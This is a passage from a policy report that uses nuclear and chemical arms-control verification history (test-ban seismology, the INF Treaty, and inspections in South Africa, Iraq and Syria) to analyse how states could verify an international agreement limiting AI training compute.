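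| Alarm if the estimate exceeds | Chance of accusing a party that tested at exactly 150 kilotons | Chance of missing a 300-kiloton test |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons | 50% | 2.5% |
| 200 kilotons | 21% | 13% |
| 250 kilotons | 7% | 30% |
| 300 kilotons | 2.5% | 50% |

Only better evidence reduces both false alarms and missed violations. Averaging three independent seismic methods, each with a factor-of-2 uncertainty, would cut the uncertainty to a factor of 1.5. An alarm set at 200 kilotons would then wrongly flag about 8 per cent of tests at the limit and miss about 2 per cent of 300-kiloton tests.

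The American estimates were also too high on average. Hot rock under the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, so a formula based on Nevada tests overestimated the size of explosions elsewhere. It put an 80-kiloton test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. In 1977 a US Air Force review panel agreed that estimates of Soviet tests needed a correction, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating the tests. The smaller correction made a missed violation less likely but a false alarm more likely. Van der Vink and Paine blame it for the US government's repeated claims, from 1981 to 1990, that the Soviet Union had probably broken the treaty. With the best correction, they write, the Soviet results were consistent with tests at or below the limit.

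### When does cheating not pay?

A verifier that wants to deter cheating doesn't have to be certain of catching it. Let *G* be what a party gains if it cheats undetected, *L* what it loses if caught, and *p* the detection probability. Cheating then brings (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average. If complying brings zero, cheating does not pay when

> p > G / (G + L)

If the gain and the loss are equal, *p* must exceed 50 per cent. If the gain is nine times the loss, *p* must exceed 90 per cent, and if the gain is 99 times the loss, *p* must exceed 99 per cent. A government that expects a covert AI project to bring a few months' commercial advantage might therefore be easy to deter, but one that expects a permanent and decisive lead might not be, because no penalty its rivals could impose would come close to the gain.

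*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) reaches a similar result with a more elaborate model of two states bargaining over arms. The stronger the temptation to cheat, the better the monitoring has to be. In the paper's example, a state with advanced nuclear technology needs closer monitoring under a limit of zero weapons than under a limit of a hundred, because a few secret weapons would change the balance of power more. By the same reasoning, a strict limit on AI training may need closer monitoring than a loose one, and not only because fewer chips are needed to break it.

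The loss *L* depends on whether other governments are willing to act. In the 1980s, the Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* complained that the Soviet Union had kept the gains from its violations because Washington had not responded effectively since 1961. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) still describes Washington as "loath" to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms-control process. Both organisations are critics of arms-control policy, but their point follows from the formula. If *L* falls from *G* to half of *G*, the required detection probability rises from 50 to 67 per cent, and if violators lose nothing, even a very good verifier won't deter them.

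False alarms weaken deterrence too, because they make compliance less attractive. Suppose a party that complies has a probability *q* of suffering the same punishment by mistake. The condition becomes

> p > (G + qL) / (G + L)

When the gain equals the loss, a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent raises the required detection probability from 50 to 60 per cent. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model. They say that a modest rate would not change their results qualitatively, but that a deal becomes harder to sustain as the rate rises.

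All these formulas assume that a party caught cheating loses what it gained. If the verifier discovers a training run only after the developer has finished it and copied the weights, the violator may suffer the penalty and keep the model. Cheating then brings *G* − *pL*, and the condition without false alarms becomes the same as the rule in the draft design for network monitoring:

> p > G / L

If the gain is half the loss, late detection raises the required probability from 33 to 50 per cent. If the gain equals or exceeds the loss, no probability of late detection is enough. Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues similarly in War on the Rocks that finding a prohibited run that late provides information but not a warning.

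Governments can't look up each other's values of *G* and *L*, and officials within a government may disagree about its own. When one official would accept a 60 per cent chance of detection and another demands 99 per cent, the formula shows that they are assuming different values of *G* or *L*.

### Adequate and effective verification

Arms-control officials have usually described the required standard in words instead of probabilities. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Nixon and Ford administrations considered the factor-of-2 uncertainty in measuring Soviet tests "adequate". The administrations expected to detect a sustained programme of tests above 150 kilotons, and thought that any single test they mismeasured would give the Soviets too little military advantage to matter. The treaty also tolerated one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

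Reagan's officials spoke of "effective" verification, notably when they defended the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a whole class of land-based missiles. Even so, they did not promise to find every missile. According to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, Paul Nitze told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that no regime could rule out hidden missiles, but that the Soviet Union could keep a "clandestine, militarily significant force only at great cost and risk". CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* argues in more detail that the Soviet Union might hide some missiles, but could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing. It concludes that the regime therefore met "the standard of effective verification".

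The two standards are hard to tell apart in these statements. Under both, small violations may go undetected, and the test is whether a significant one would. Time's *Missiles INF Faces a Final Hurdle* reported that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the INF Treaty "adequately verifiable". William Colby, a former CIA director, made the same distinction when he said the Soviet Union could hide "a single weapon, or several weapons" but not "an effective military force", according to the Los Angeles Times (1988).

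However, the same administration applied a much stricter standard to nuclear tests. In June 1988 the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency testified that the aim was to verify Soviet compliance "beyond reasonable doubt". He said the United States could not yet do so, and gave this as the reason for calling Soviet violations likely. Van der Vink and Paine object that he treated uncertainty as evidence of cheating.

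The argument for the INF Treaty does not apply easily to AI. Hidden missiles lose value when nobody can test them or practise with them, but a covert data centre can train, test and use a model without anything leaving the building. A few hidden missiles also made little difference between two countries that had thousands of other nuclear weapons, whereas a few thousand hidden chips might make a large difference if everyone else had stopped training.

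### Three inspections or seven?

In the test-ban talks of early 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, but the number of inspections attracted attention because the difference seemed too small a reason for the talks to fail.

An invented example shows what the difference between three and seven inspections could have meant. Suppose seismographs recorded 20 events a year that might be either earthquakes or secret tests, and an inspector who visited the site of a test would always recognise it. If one event was a test, three random inspections would have a 15 per cent chance of finding it and seven would have a 35 per cent chance. If five were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 60 per cent with three inspections and 92 per cent with seven.

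A government that worried about a series of tests might accept three inspections, while one that thought a single test was dangerous might find even seven too few. Under the deterrence condition, a 15 per cent chance of detection deters a single test only if the loss from exposure is at least 5.7 times the gain, and a 35 per cent chance does so if the loss is at least 1.9 times the gain. Seismologists could estimate how many events were ambiguous, but not how much a secret test would help the Soviet Union or how severely the United States would respond.

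Each additional inspection also brought foreign inspectors onto Soviet territory. *The politics of verification*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in 1985, traces a basic disagreement over inspection back to 1946. American negotiators thought promises to disarm were empty without an agreed system of control, while Soviet negotiators considered inspection without disarmament to be espionage. During the earlier test-ban talks, the Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin compared the American position to arguing about how to preserve a bearskin while the bear was still alive.

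SIPRI thinks the Soviet fear was partly justified. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which each country could photograph the other from the air. The photographs could have reduced the fear of a surprise attack. They would also have helped the US Air Force, which had the weapons to strike Soviet nuclear forces but lacked accurate information on the targets' locations.

### Access that reassures one side and exposes the other

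Coe and Vaynman argue that this conflict between transparency and security is the main reason why arms control is rare. In their model, an agreement that depends on access must meet two requirements. The access must give the verifier a high enough chance of detecting cheating. It must not reveal so much that the verifying state would do better to exploit the information, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than to keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if

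> access needed to deter cheating ≤ access the inspected party can safely allow

Suppose the United States needed an 80 per cent chance of detecting a Chinese violation, but China could safely allow only enough access for a 60 per cent chance. No deal would be possible, even if both countries would benefit from one and neither intended to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if access revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The parties could keep increasing access until it was enough, and would never need perfect monitoring. This holds even when a violator could gain a decisive weapon quickly. They explain that the other state would learn what the violator was doing as soon as it would have without a deal, and could respond in the same way. In practice, a government that kept the agreement might fall behind in its own preparations,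 which would make a sudden violation more damaging.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies and newspapers could count without inspections. They didn't agree to limits on armies or air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, and France might then have doubted British promises to defend it.

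In Iraq after 1991, the office responsible for hiding weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors had good reason to investigate it. But the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, which gave him good reason to keep inspectors out even after he had stopped the programmes. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons to hide.

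The INF Treaty shows how the parties can sometimes reduce the conflict between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", but later decided that it didn't want Soviet inspectors to have the same access to its secret factories. The two sides settled for inspections at fewer places. At one Soviet missile factory, the Americans used a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Some violations could be hidden from this system, but both governments considered the remaining risk acceptable.

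Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in these periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important but doesn't show that the conflict was decisive in each one. Officials who opposed an agreement for other reasons could also have cited the danger of espionage.

For AI, the conflict looks moderately severe. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technologies with both civilian and military uses affect cooperation. Daley uses this work to compare missile silos, which are easy to recognise and separate from civilian industry, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large data centre is as visible as a silo. But like a fermenter, it can do permitted and prohibited work on the same equipment, and the next rack may hold commercial or military secrets.

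### Adequacy as a political settlement

Governments might also disagree about verification because some officials don't want the limit. In *The Politics of Verification*, Gallagher (2003) studied nuclear test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. She concluded that agreements depend on compromises about verification and on coalitions that cross both national borders and party lines. Daley reads her as saying that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable standards, but political actors choose among them.

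One of his examples is cavity decoupling, the muffling of a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but seismology alone did not determine whether a test ban was acceptable. Opponents could assume that decoupling would work well in practice and reject any treaty that left it possible, while supporters could emphasise how difficult it would be and what would happen to a government caught doing it.

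Some demands for verification were not meant to succeed. SIPRI cites the memoirs of Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation in the strategic arms talks of the early 1970s. President Nixon told the delegation to demand on-site inspection if the Soviet Union proposed banning missiles with multiple warheads, and Smith thought Nixon must have known that Moscow would almost certainly refuse.

Van der Vink and Paine describe a similar tactic in the 1980s. The Reagan administration dismissed seismic monitoring and promoted CORRTEX, which measures an explosion with a cable in a nearby hole. CORRTEX works only when the testing country announces where and when it will test, so it is useless for enforcing a complete ban. A former Pentagon official said some colleagues considered this an advantage. The administration also refused to release Soviet data that could have helped outsiders judge seismic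 methods, although Moscow had given permission. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, and the paper openly criticizes the administration. However, the former official's account supports the paper's interpretation.

Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that domestic politics matters but see it as a consequence of the conflict over access. They argue that hawks object because the other side refuses monitoring intrusive enough to satisfy them. This explanation fits the INF negotiations fairly well but fits the dispute over nuclear tests less well, since the officials who promoted CORRTEX did not want a complete ban, even a verifiable one.

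In the United States, a treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so slightly more than a third of senators can block one by declaring the verification inadequate. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, told Shapira he considers an AI treaty a "non-starter" for this reason. He thinks a disaster might instead push the two presidents to agree directly. Even then, he says, the United States lacks the technology to be confident that China has stopped.

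### How doubt and secrecy feed each other

Daley argues that the conflict over access and the politics of adequacy make each other worse. Under his hypothetical agreement between the United States and China, the process could go as follows:

1. The inspected party worries about what the monitoring data could reveal, so it limits access.
2. With less access, the verifier has more doubt about compliance.
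3. Domestic opponents point to the doubt and demand a higher standard of proof.
4. To meet that standard, the verifier asks for more access.
5. The inspected party worries more and resists again.

The AI systems that help a verifier recognise forbidden training can also extract secrets from harmless-looking data. Reports on total chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of faulty chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected party must also consider what better systems might learn from the same records years later. Improvements in algorithms can also make the threshold out of date, which gives opponents another reason to call the verification inadequate. Daley therefore thinks a better monitoring system could make agreement harder to reach.

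Technical progress has sometimes made arms control easier. According to Coe and Vaynman, satellites made the first strategic arms agreement possible because each side could count the other's missile silos without entering the country. The sensor at the Soviet missile factory also reduced the access the Americans needed. So new technology can help when it replaces access, or when it lets inspectors answer a narrow question without collecting much else. Daley's warning applies best to monitoring that collects detailed records from inside a facility.

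His main remedy is "filterability". The parties should design each monitoring channel so that they can separate evidence of compliance from other information and the inspected party can check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. Before adopting a channel, they should test what it leaks when someone queries it repeatedly or combines the results with other data.

SIPRI's *Technology and politics* describes a case in which such a separation would have been difficult. During test flights, missiles send back measurements by radio. The unratified SALT II Treaty of 1979 banned concealing these data when that would impede verification, but otherwise allowed encryption. The United States needed the data to check how much weight a missile could carry, which the treaty limited. The same data helped it estimate the missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit and the Soviet Union wanted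 to keep secret. The Soviet Union encrypted more and more of its data, and in 1984 Reagan accused it of a violation.

Daley also wants experts to test the doubts. If opponents claim that a form of evasion would defeat the agreement, researchers should examine the claim using assumptions both sides accepted beforehand. They should disclose their funding, let others repeat the work and publish their result as a range. A trusted panel could handle the sensitive methods in private and release only its conclusions. Such testing could stop opponents from reviving the same technical objection whenever an agreement was close, but it would fail if the parties didn't trust the panel.

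Joint testing could begin before formal negotiations. Scientists from several countries spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises. He would also add monitoring during training, rapid challenges and graduated penalties, so that detection comes early enough to matter.

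Much of this is untested, as he partly acknowledges. He assumes, without trying to prove it, that both countries could gain from such an agreement. A country that expected a decisive lead would have little reason to warn its rival. He calls it conjecture that monitoring of advanced AI chips could be filterable against a hostile state. The research he cites measured and reduced leaks in six limited tasks, not in a whole system under attack. His feedback loop is plausible, but he assembled it from nuclear history, and no AI agreement exists yet to show how strong it would be.

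### Who built the instrument?

Even a monitoring device that reveals very little is useless if one side refuses to install it or trust its readings. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. Justified or not, such suspicion might lead China to reject a location check, or any other evidence of compliance, that relied on an American company's hardware.

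A verifier's own export controls can also prevent it from bringing its own equipment. In 1979, during talks on a complete test ban, the United States proposed an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk. The Soviet Union accepted a few months later. By then, according to van der Vink and Paine, the United States had decided that it could not supply the equipment because of the technology controls it had imposed after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. American export controls on AI chips could similarly block equipment for checking Chinese data centres if it contained restricted chips.

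Both sides can install their own instruments and compare the results, as the draft design for network monitoring proposes for AI data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union tried something similar in 1988, when Soviet scientists observed an American nuclear test in Nevada. CORRTEX, the method the United States preferred, put the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently above the treaty's limit. Soviet seismic instruments, which American specialists had called unreliable, put it at 140. American officials said the test had clearly been within the limit, while the Soviet news agency reported that an American instrument had registered a violation by the United States.

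Both instruments may have been working properly. The Reagan administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, and the two results differed by less than that. But if an ordinary measurement error can put an honest party over the limit, the parties need to agree beforehand how to treat conflicting results, including who decides.

A third party could operate the instruments and tell each side only whether the other had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could, in principle, remove the conflict between transparency and security. Both sides would have to believe that the third party would report violations by either side, and that neither could use it for spying. Iraq had reason to doubt the second, because the CIA reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection teams there.

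## What happened when past inspectors could not close the accounts?

In South Africa, Iraq and Syria, inspectors compared a government's declaration of its weapons or nuclear material with the surviving evidence and found differences they could not fully explain. Other governments accepted the remaining doubt about South Africa, went to war over the doubt about Iraq, and argued for more than a decade over the doubt about Syria.

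### South Africa's uranium balance

South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and most of the parts for a seventh. In February 1990 its president ordered engineers to dismantle them. By September 1991 the state arms company had melted down the highly enriched uranium from the weapons and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation. Ten days after the last of it arrived, the government signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA. In October the government declared its nuclear material and facilities but did not reveal that it had ever had nuclear weapons.

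The IAEA's member states asked the agency to check whether the declaration was complete. Inspectors used a form of the material accounting described earlier. An enrichment plant separates uranium into an enriched product and depleted leftovers, so the uranium-235 should balance:

> uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses

If less uranium comes out of an enrichment plant than went in, the difference could be undeclared bomb material. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported apparent discrepancies at both of the country's enrichment plants, the pilot plant that had made the uranium for its weapons and a larger plant that made reactor fuel.

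The likely cause was measurement error. The operator had measured its enriched uranium properly, but had no formal system for checking its measurements of depleted uranium, which managers thought had little financial value. Small errors in these measurements can matter a great deal. If a hypothetical plant had 500 tonnes of depleted uranium and its records misstated the uranium-235 content by 0.01 percentage points, its balance would be off by 50 kg, twice the amount of uranium-235 that the IAEA treats as significant in highly enriched uranium.

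The inspectors therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on those measurements. They examined the pilot plant's electricity use since 1980, its operating settings and when each section was available, and found these consistent with the declared output. They were lucky that many of the records went back to the mid-1970s, because the rules required operators to keep them for only five years. The inspectors could visit every site they asked to see, but South Africa withheld shipping documents that would have identified its foreign uranium suppliers.

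In September 1992 the IAEA announced that its team had "found no evidence" that South Africa's declared inventory was incomplete, but it did not say that the inventory was complete. It considered the declared amounts consistent with the historical records, allowing for the difficulty of evaluating 15 years of data and the quality of the accounting at the time. The General Conference, which includes all IAEA member states, took note of the report and asked South Africa to keep cooperating.

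Six months later, on 24 March 1993, President de Klerk revealed the weapons programme. The inspectors had visited one of its sites in 1992 without recognising it. Acting on information they had received, they had asked to see Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert. They found a building with a large concrete ramp on its floor, took samples and reported no evidence of nuclear tests there. Apparently there had been none, but South Africa had dug two shafts at Vastrap in the 1970s for underground tests.

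The announcement led to a second investigation, this time with nuclear weapons experts. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the government had destroyed most of the programme's classified documents by the day before de Klerk spoke. Enough records survived for the inspectors to trace the highly enriched uranium into the programme and back out. There were no records for the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices, or for the dismantling of the first device. The inspectors recommended destroying the remaining archive after three months, presumably because it could have helped someone else build a weapon. Destroying it would also have made it harder for anyone to reopen the investigation.

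By September 1993, further work on the pilot plant's records had substantially reduced its discrepancy. The IAEA thought it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's uranium balanced and that the plant could have produced about as much highly enriched uranium as South Africa had declared. The discrepancy at the reactor-fuel plant, which the inspectors had given lower priority, was still unresolved. Neither report gives the size of either discrepancy, so an outsider can't judge how much uranium the IAEA was prepared to attribute to measurement error. No evidence of a hidden stock seems to have emerged since.

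### Missing records in Iraq

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations Security Council required it to give up, under inspection, its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Iraq declared some of what it had. It secretly destroyed other weapons that summer and could later produce few records of having done so. Inspectors supervised the destruction of much of the rest, but they left in December 1998 with many questions unanswered. A new inspectorate, UNMOVIC, resumed the work in November 2002 under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. On 7 December Iraq submitted another declaration, in which it maintained that it had no banned weapons left.

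The gaps included Iraq's anthrax and chemical bombs. Iraq said it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed all of it in 1991, but had no convincing evidence of the destruction. It also said it had used 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran, but an Iraqi air force document put the number at 13,000. In January 2003 Blix told the Security Council that the other 6,500 bombs, which could have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent, were unaccounted for.

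On 6 March the inspectors completed a 173-page working document, *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (UNMOVIC, 2003). It sorted the open issues into 29 clusters, each ending with questions for Iraq (UN News, *UN to release list of remaining tasks for complete Iraqi disarmament*, 2003). By contrast, according to the IAEA (2003), no nuclear disarmament issues remained unresolved as of December 1998. The Arms Control Association noted that inspectors had found it much harder to account for the other weapons. One probable reason is that making bomb-grade uranium takes large, specialised plants, whereas a laboratory can grow anthrax from a small sample.

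Blix told the Security Council that he could neither assume that the missing weapons existed nor rule it out. If Iraq had them, he said, it should hand them over, and if not, it should provide "credible accounts" of what had happened to them. He also thought that a country with an administration as developed as Iraq's should have more documents. Since few had appeared, he wanted to interview the people who had taken part.

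By 7 March, Blix's inspectors had found no underground facilities for making or storing chemical or biological weapons. Iraq had also begun destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles, whose range exceeded the permitted limit. Blix called the destruction a "substantial measure of disarmament", according to the Iraq Inquiry, the British public inquiry into the war. He expected the remaining work to take months.

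Other officials treated the gaps as evidence of hidden weapons. On 5 February the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, cited the 6,500 bombs to the Security Council, together with intelligence about Iraqi concealment. He estimated that Iraq had 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agent. The Congressional Research Service (2003) reported in March that Council members seemed to agree that Iraq had not fully cooperated, but disagreed about whether to continue inspections or go to war.

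A draft resolution backed by the United States, Britain and Spain would have given Iraq until 17 March to show full cooperation. Iraq would have had to surrender its banned weapons and "all information regarding prior destruction of such items", according to the text quoted by the Iraq Inquiry. A government that had destroyed its weapons without keeping records could not have supplied much of this information. The sponsors abandoned the draft when it was clear they could not get it passed, and the invasion began on 20 March.

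How much missing records should have counted depends on how likely they were if Iraq was telling the truth. Let *p* be the probability of hidden weapons before considering the records, *h* the chance that records would be missing if Iraq had hidden weapons, and *c* the chance that they would be missing if it had destroyed them. Then

> probability of hidden weapons, given missing records = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × c)

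Suppose, using invented figures, that *p* is 50 per cent and *h* is 95 per cent. If an honest Iraq would almost certainly have kept good records, *c* might be 10 per cent, and the missing records would raise the probability of hidden weapons to 90 per cent. If Iraq had destroyed its weapons hurriedly and in secret, *c* might be 80 per cent, and the missing records would raise that probability only to 54 per cent. The result therefore depended heavily on Blix's assumption about Iraqi administration.

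Even governments that agreed on the probability could have disagreed about war. If *W* is the harm done by a mistaken war and *H* the harm done by leaving real weapons in place, war is the lesser risk when

> probability of hidden weapons > W / (W + H)

At 54 per cent, a government that considered the two harms equal would choose war, because its threshold would be 50 per cent. A government that considered a mistaken war twice as harmful would not choose war, because its threshold would be 67 per cent. The formula leaves out the option of a few more months of inspections, which could have improved the evidence with much less harm than a war. It also leaves out other motives, such as some American officials' wish to remove Saddam Hussein in any case.

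After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a team led by the United States, searched the country and questioned officials who no longer had to fear Saddam. In 2004 it reported that it had found no stockpiles of banned weapons. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed production. (American troops did find several thousand old chemical munitions, made before 1991, but these were leftovers and not an active arsenal.)

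The Survey Group also learned why the account of the anthrax had been so poor. Some of the scientists had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and were afraid to tell him, so they did not tell the inspectors either. Better questions might not have helped, because these scientists had more to fear from their own government than from the United Nations.

### Syria's declaration since 2013

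Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, 26 locations and 27 production facilities. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified that all 27 facilities were destroyed, and other countries destroyed the declared chemicals shipped out of Syria in 2014.

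The OPCW verified the destruction of the weapons Syria declared, but could not confirm that Syria had declared them all. Since 2014 it has raised 26 issues about the declaration and settled 7. The other 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions. The inspectors also have information that more than 100 undeclared locations may have been involved in the programme, about four times as many as Syria declared. Their conclusion hardly changed in 12 years of regular reports. The OPCW's 152nd monthly report, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), still finds that the declaration "cannot be considered as accurate and complete".

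In Syria, unlike in Iraq, there was strong evidence apart from the accounts. Syrian forces attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017, three years after the declared chemicals had left the country. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind a series of attacks in March 2017, declare all its remaining chemical weapons, and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the full conference of member states suspended some of its rights, including its vote. This was the first such penalty the organisation had imposed, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The suspension did not lead Assad to correct the declaration.

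Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors into places that had been closed to them. By late May 2026 they had visited more than 20 locations, collected 19 samples and repeatedly interviewed former chemical weapons experts. Buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. That month the inspectors also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria finds remnants of Assad’s chemical weapons* reported that Syria had counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions.

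In June the Syrian government amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, a chemical used to make nerve agents and the empty munitions, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs, its first such verification in Syria since 2014. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* (2026) points out that the bombs were unfilled, so their destruction did not account for any missing chemical agent.

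Member states restored Syria's rights in July, although inspectors had not settled the accounts. A 2021 decision had required Syria to complete all three measures before regaining its rights. In November 2025, member states authorised the Executive Council to restore the rights after considering "any progress made", which in effect allowed Syria to regain them by cooperating, even if the measures were incomplete. In May 2026, the OPCW reported that Syria had completed none of the three.

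The discoveries did not end the disagreement between governments either. The United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons* summarises a Security Council meeting in June at which Britain called the discoveries further proof of Assad's deception. France said they were only beginning to show how much he had hidden. China wanted the matter closed quickly so that Syria could rebuild. Russia said that the OPCW had compromised itself and that any findings needed careful checking, free of politics. By September, Russia was blaming the inspectors for dragging the case out for more than ten years.

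The search continues. In October, Syria's foreign minister said his government had handed over more than 100,000 documents, but that land mines, damaged sites and destroyed records were slowing the work, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. On 24 November, the OPCW's director-general announced that a team had found more equipment probably connected with making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

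Even a willing government may never be able to account for everything. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Flatoff that he did not expect ever to have a 100 per cent accurate declaration (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). Israeli air strikes on chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall may have destroyed evidence as well as weapons. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria had reported them to the inspectors, and the army opened an investigation.

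### Why governments tolerated some gaps and not others

The gaps in the accounts had different causes. South Africa's seem to have come mostly from poor measurement, Iraq's from undocumented destruction and Syria's at least partly from concealment. Inspectors could not have worked this out from the size of the gaps. They needed other evidence, and governments also relied on their opinion of the country concerned:

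| | South Africa, 1991–93 | Iraq, 2002–03 | Syria under Assad | Syria since Assad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Extensive | Good on procedure, poor on substance | Poor | Extensive |
| Records | Long production history, few weapons documents | Few for the destruction in 1991 | Inconsistent | Many new documents, others destroyed |
| Access | Every site requested | Broad, but for less than four months | Restricted | Broad, but dangerous |
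| Trust in the government | Growing | Very low | Very low | Growing |
| Response to the doubt | Continued inspections | War | Suspended rights | Restored rights |

Most of these conditions improved or worsened together, so we can't tell from three countries which mattered most. The change in Syria comes closest to a controlled comparison. The same 19 issues were open before and after the government fell, and the new discoveries suggested that the old declaration was even worse than inspectors could prove. Yet member states became more tolerant. They seem to have cared more about whether the government was helping to resolve the issues than about how much was unresolved.

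That is a sensible policy if cooperation produces evidence, as it did in Syria. But inspectors can trust a cooperative government too much. South Africa allowed every visit inspectors requested while hiding the history of its weapons. Distrust can also lead inspectors to the wrong conclusion. Saddam had deceived them so often in the 1990s that they had little reason to believe him when he finally told the truth about his stockpiles.

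The stakes also differed. South Africa was voluntarily giving up a small arsenal, and a mistake in its accounts would have hidden enough material for perhaps a few bombs. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US officials feared that Iraq might give weapons to terrorists, and many thought even a small chance of this was intolerable. Assad had repeatedly used his chemical weapons, but governments that doubted his declaration mostly used diplomatic penalties and occasional air strikes.

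Parties to an AI agreement could apply some of these lessons before verification begins. The electricity records that helped South Africa were useful because its engineers had made them for ordinary purposes, years before anyone planned to inspect them. Data-centre operators could likewise start preserving power readings, job logs and maintenance records now. The parties could also require a witness whenever chips are scrapped, which would prevent disputes like the one over Iraq's secret destruction of weapons. For chips already scrapped, they would need to agree on what evidence is sufficient, such as interviews with the recyclers or a sample of the remains, so that an honest company with poor records could still clear itself.

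### Where the comparison with AI fails

A chip, like a piece of weapons material, can't be in two places at once. Once the inspectors in South Africa had traced the uranium back to the Atomic Energy Corporation and measured it, they knew that this particular uranium was no longer in a bomb. Model weights would not have given them the same assurance, because a government can hand over the weights and keep a copy.

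In South Africa, inspectors estimated how much a plant could have produced. For AI, inspectors might be able to use chip numbers and electricity records to estimate the most training a data centre could have done, but not how many copies of the resulting weights exist. Finding and destroying a copy would also be less reassuring than destroying one of Syria's bombs, because the owner might have other copies and be no worse off.

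Hidden weapons can also become less useful over time. Anthrax needs suitable storage, and many of Iraq's nerve agents were so impure that they would have broken down within a few years. Hidden model weights and chips can instead become more useful.

Slow investigations are more dangerous when the compute needed for a given capability is falling. The IAEA took about 22 months from its first inspections in South Africa to its report of September 1993. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, it would fall about 7.5-fold in that time, so a hidden group of chips too small to matter at the start could matter by the end. Inspectors missed Syria's undeclared bombs for more than 12 years. If the same rate lasted that long, which it might not, the compute needed would fall about a millionfold.

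Finally, all three inspected countries were much weaker than the states demanding answers, and in Iraq and Syria much of the truth came out only after the government fell. Inspectors of American or Chinese data centres could not expect either advantage. If the accounts did not balance, the government would probably still be in power, with its own chips and nuclear weapons. Other countries would have to decide how to respond without being able to force it to admit inspectors.

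## Should technical verifiers or political bodies certify compliance?

In South Africa, Iraq and Syria, inspectors reported what they could not account for, and governments decided how to respond. In between, someone had to decide whether the country had broken its obligations. Negotiators of an AI agreement could easily run these decisions together by telling a single body to "certify compliance". Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a party has complied, but the word can cover four separate acts:

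1. **Reporting measurements:** the verifier states how many chip-hours were available and how many it has matched to declared work or idle time.
2. **Judging the fit:** someone decides whether the gap is too large for measurement error to explain.
3. **Finding a violation:** someone decides whether the party has broken the agreement.
4. **Choosing the response:** someone decides whether to ask questions, demand access, impose sanctions or do nothing.

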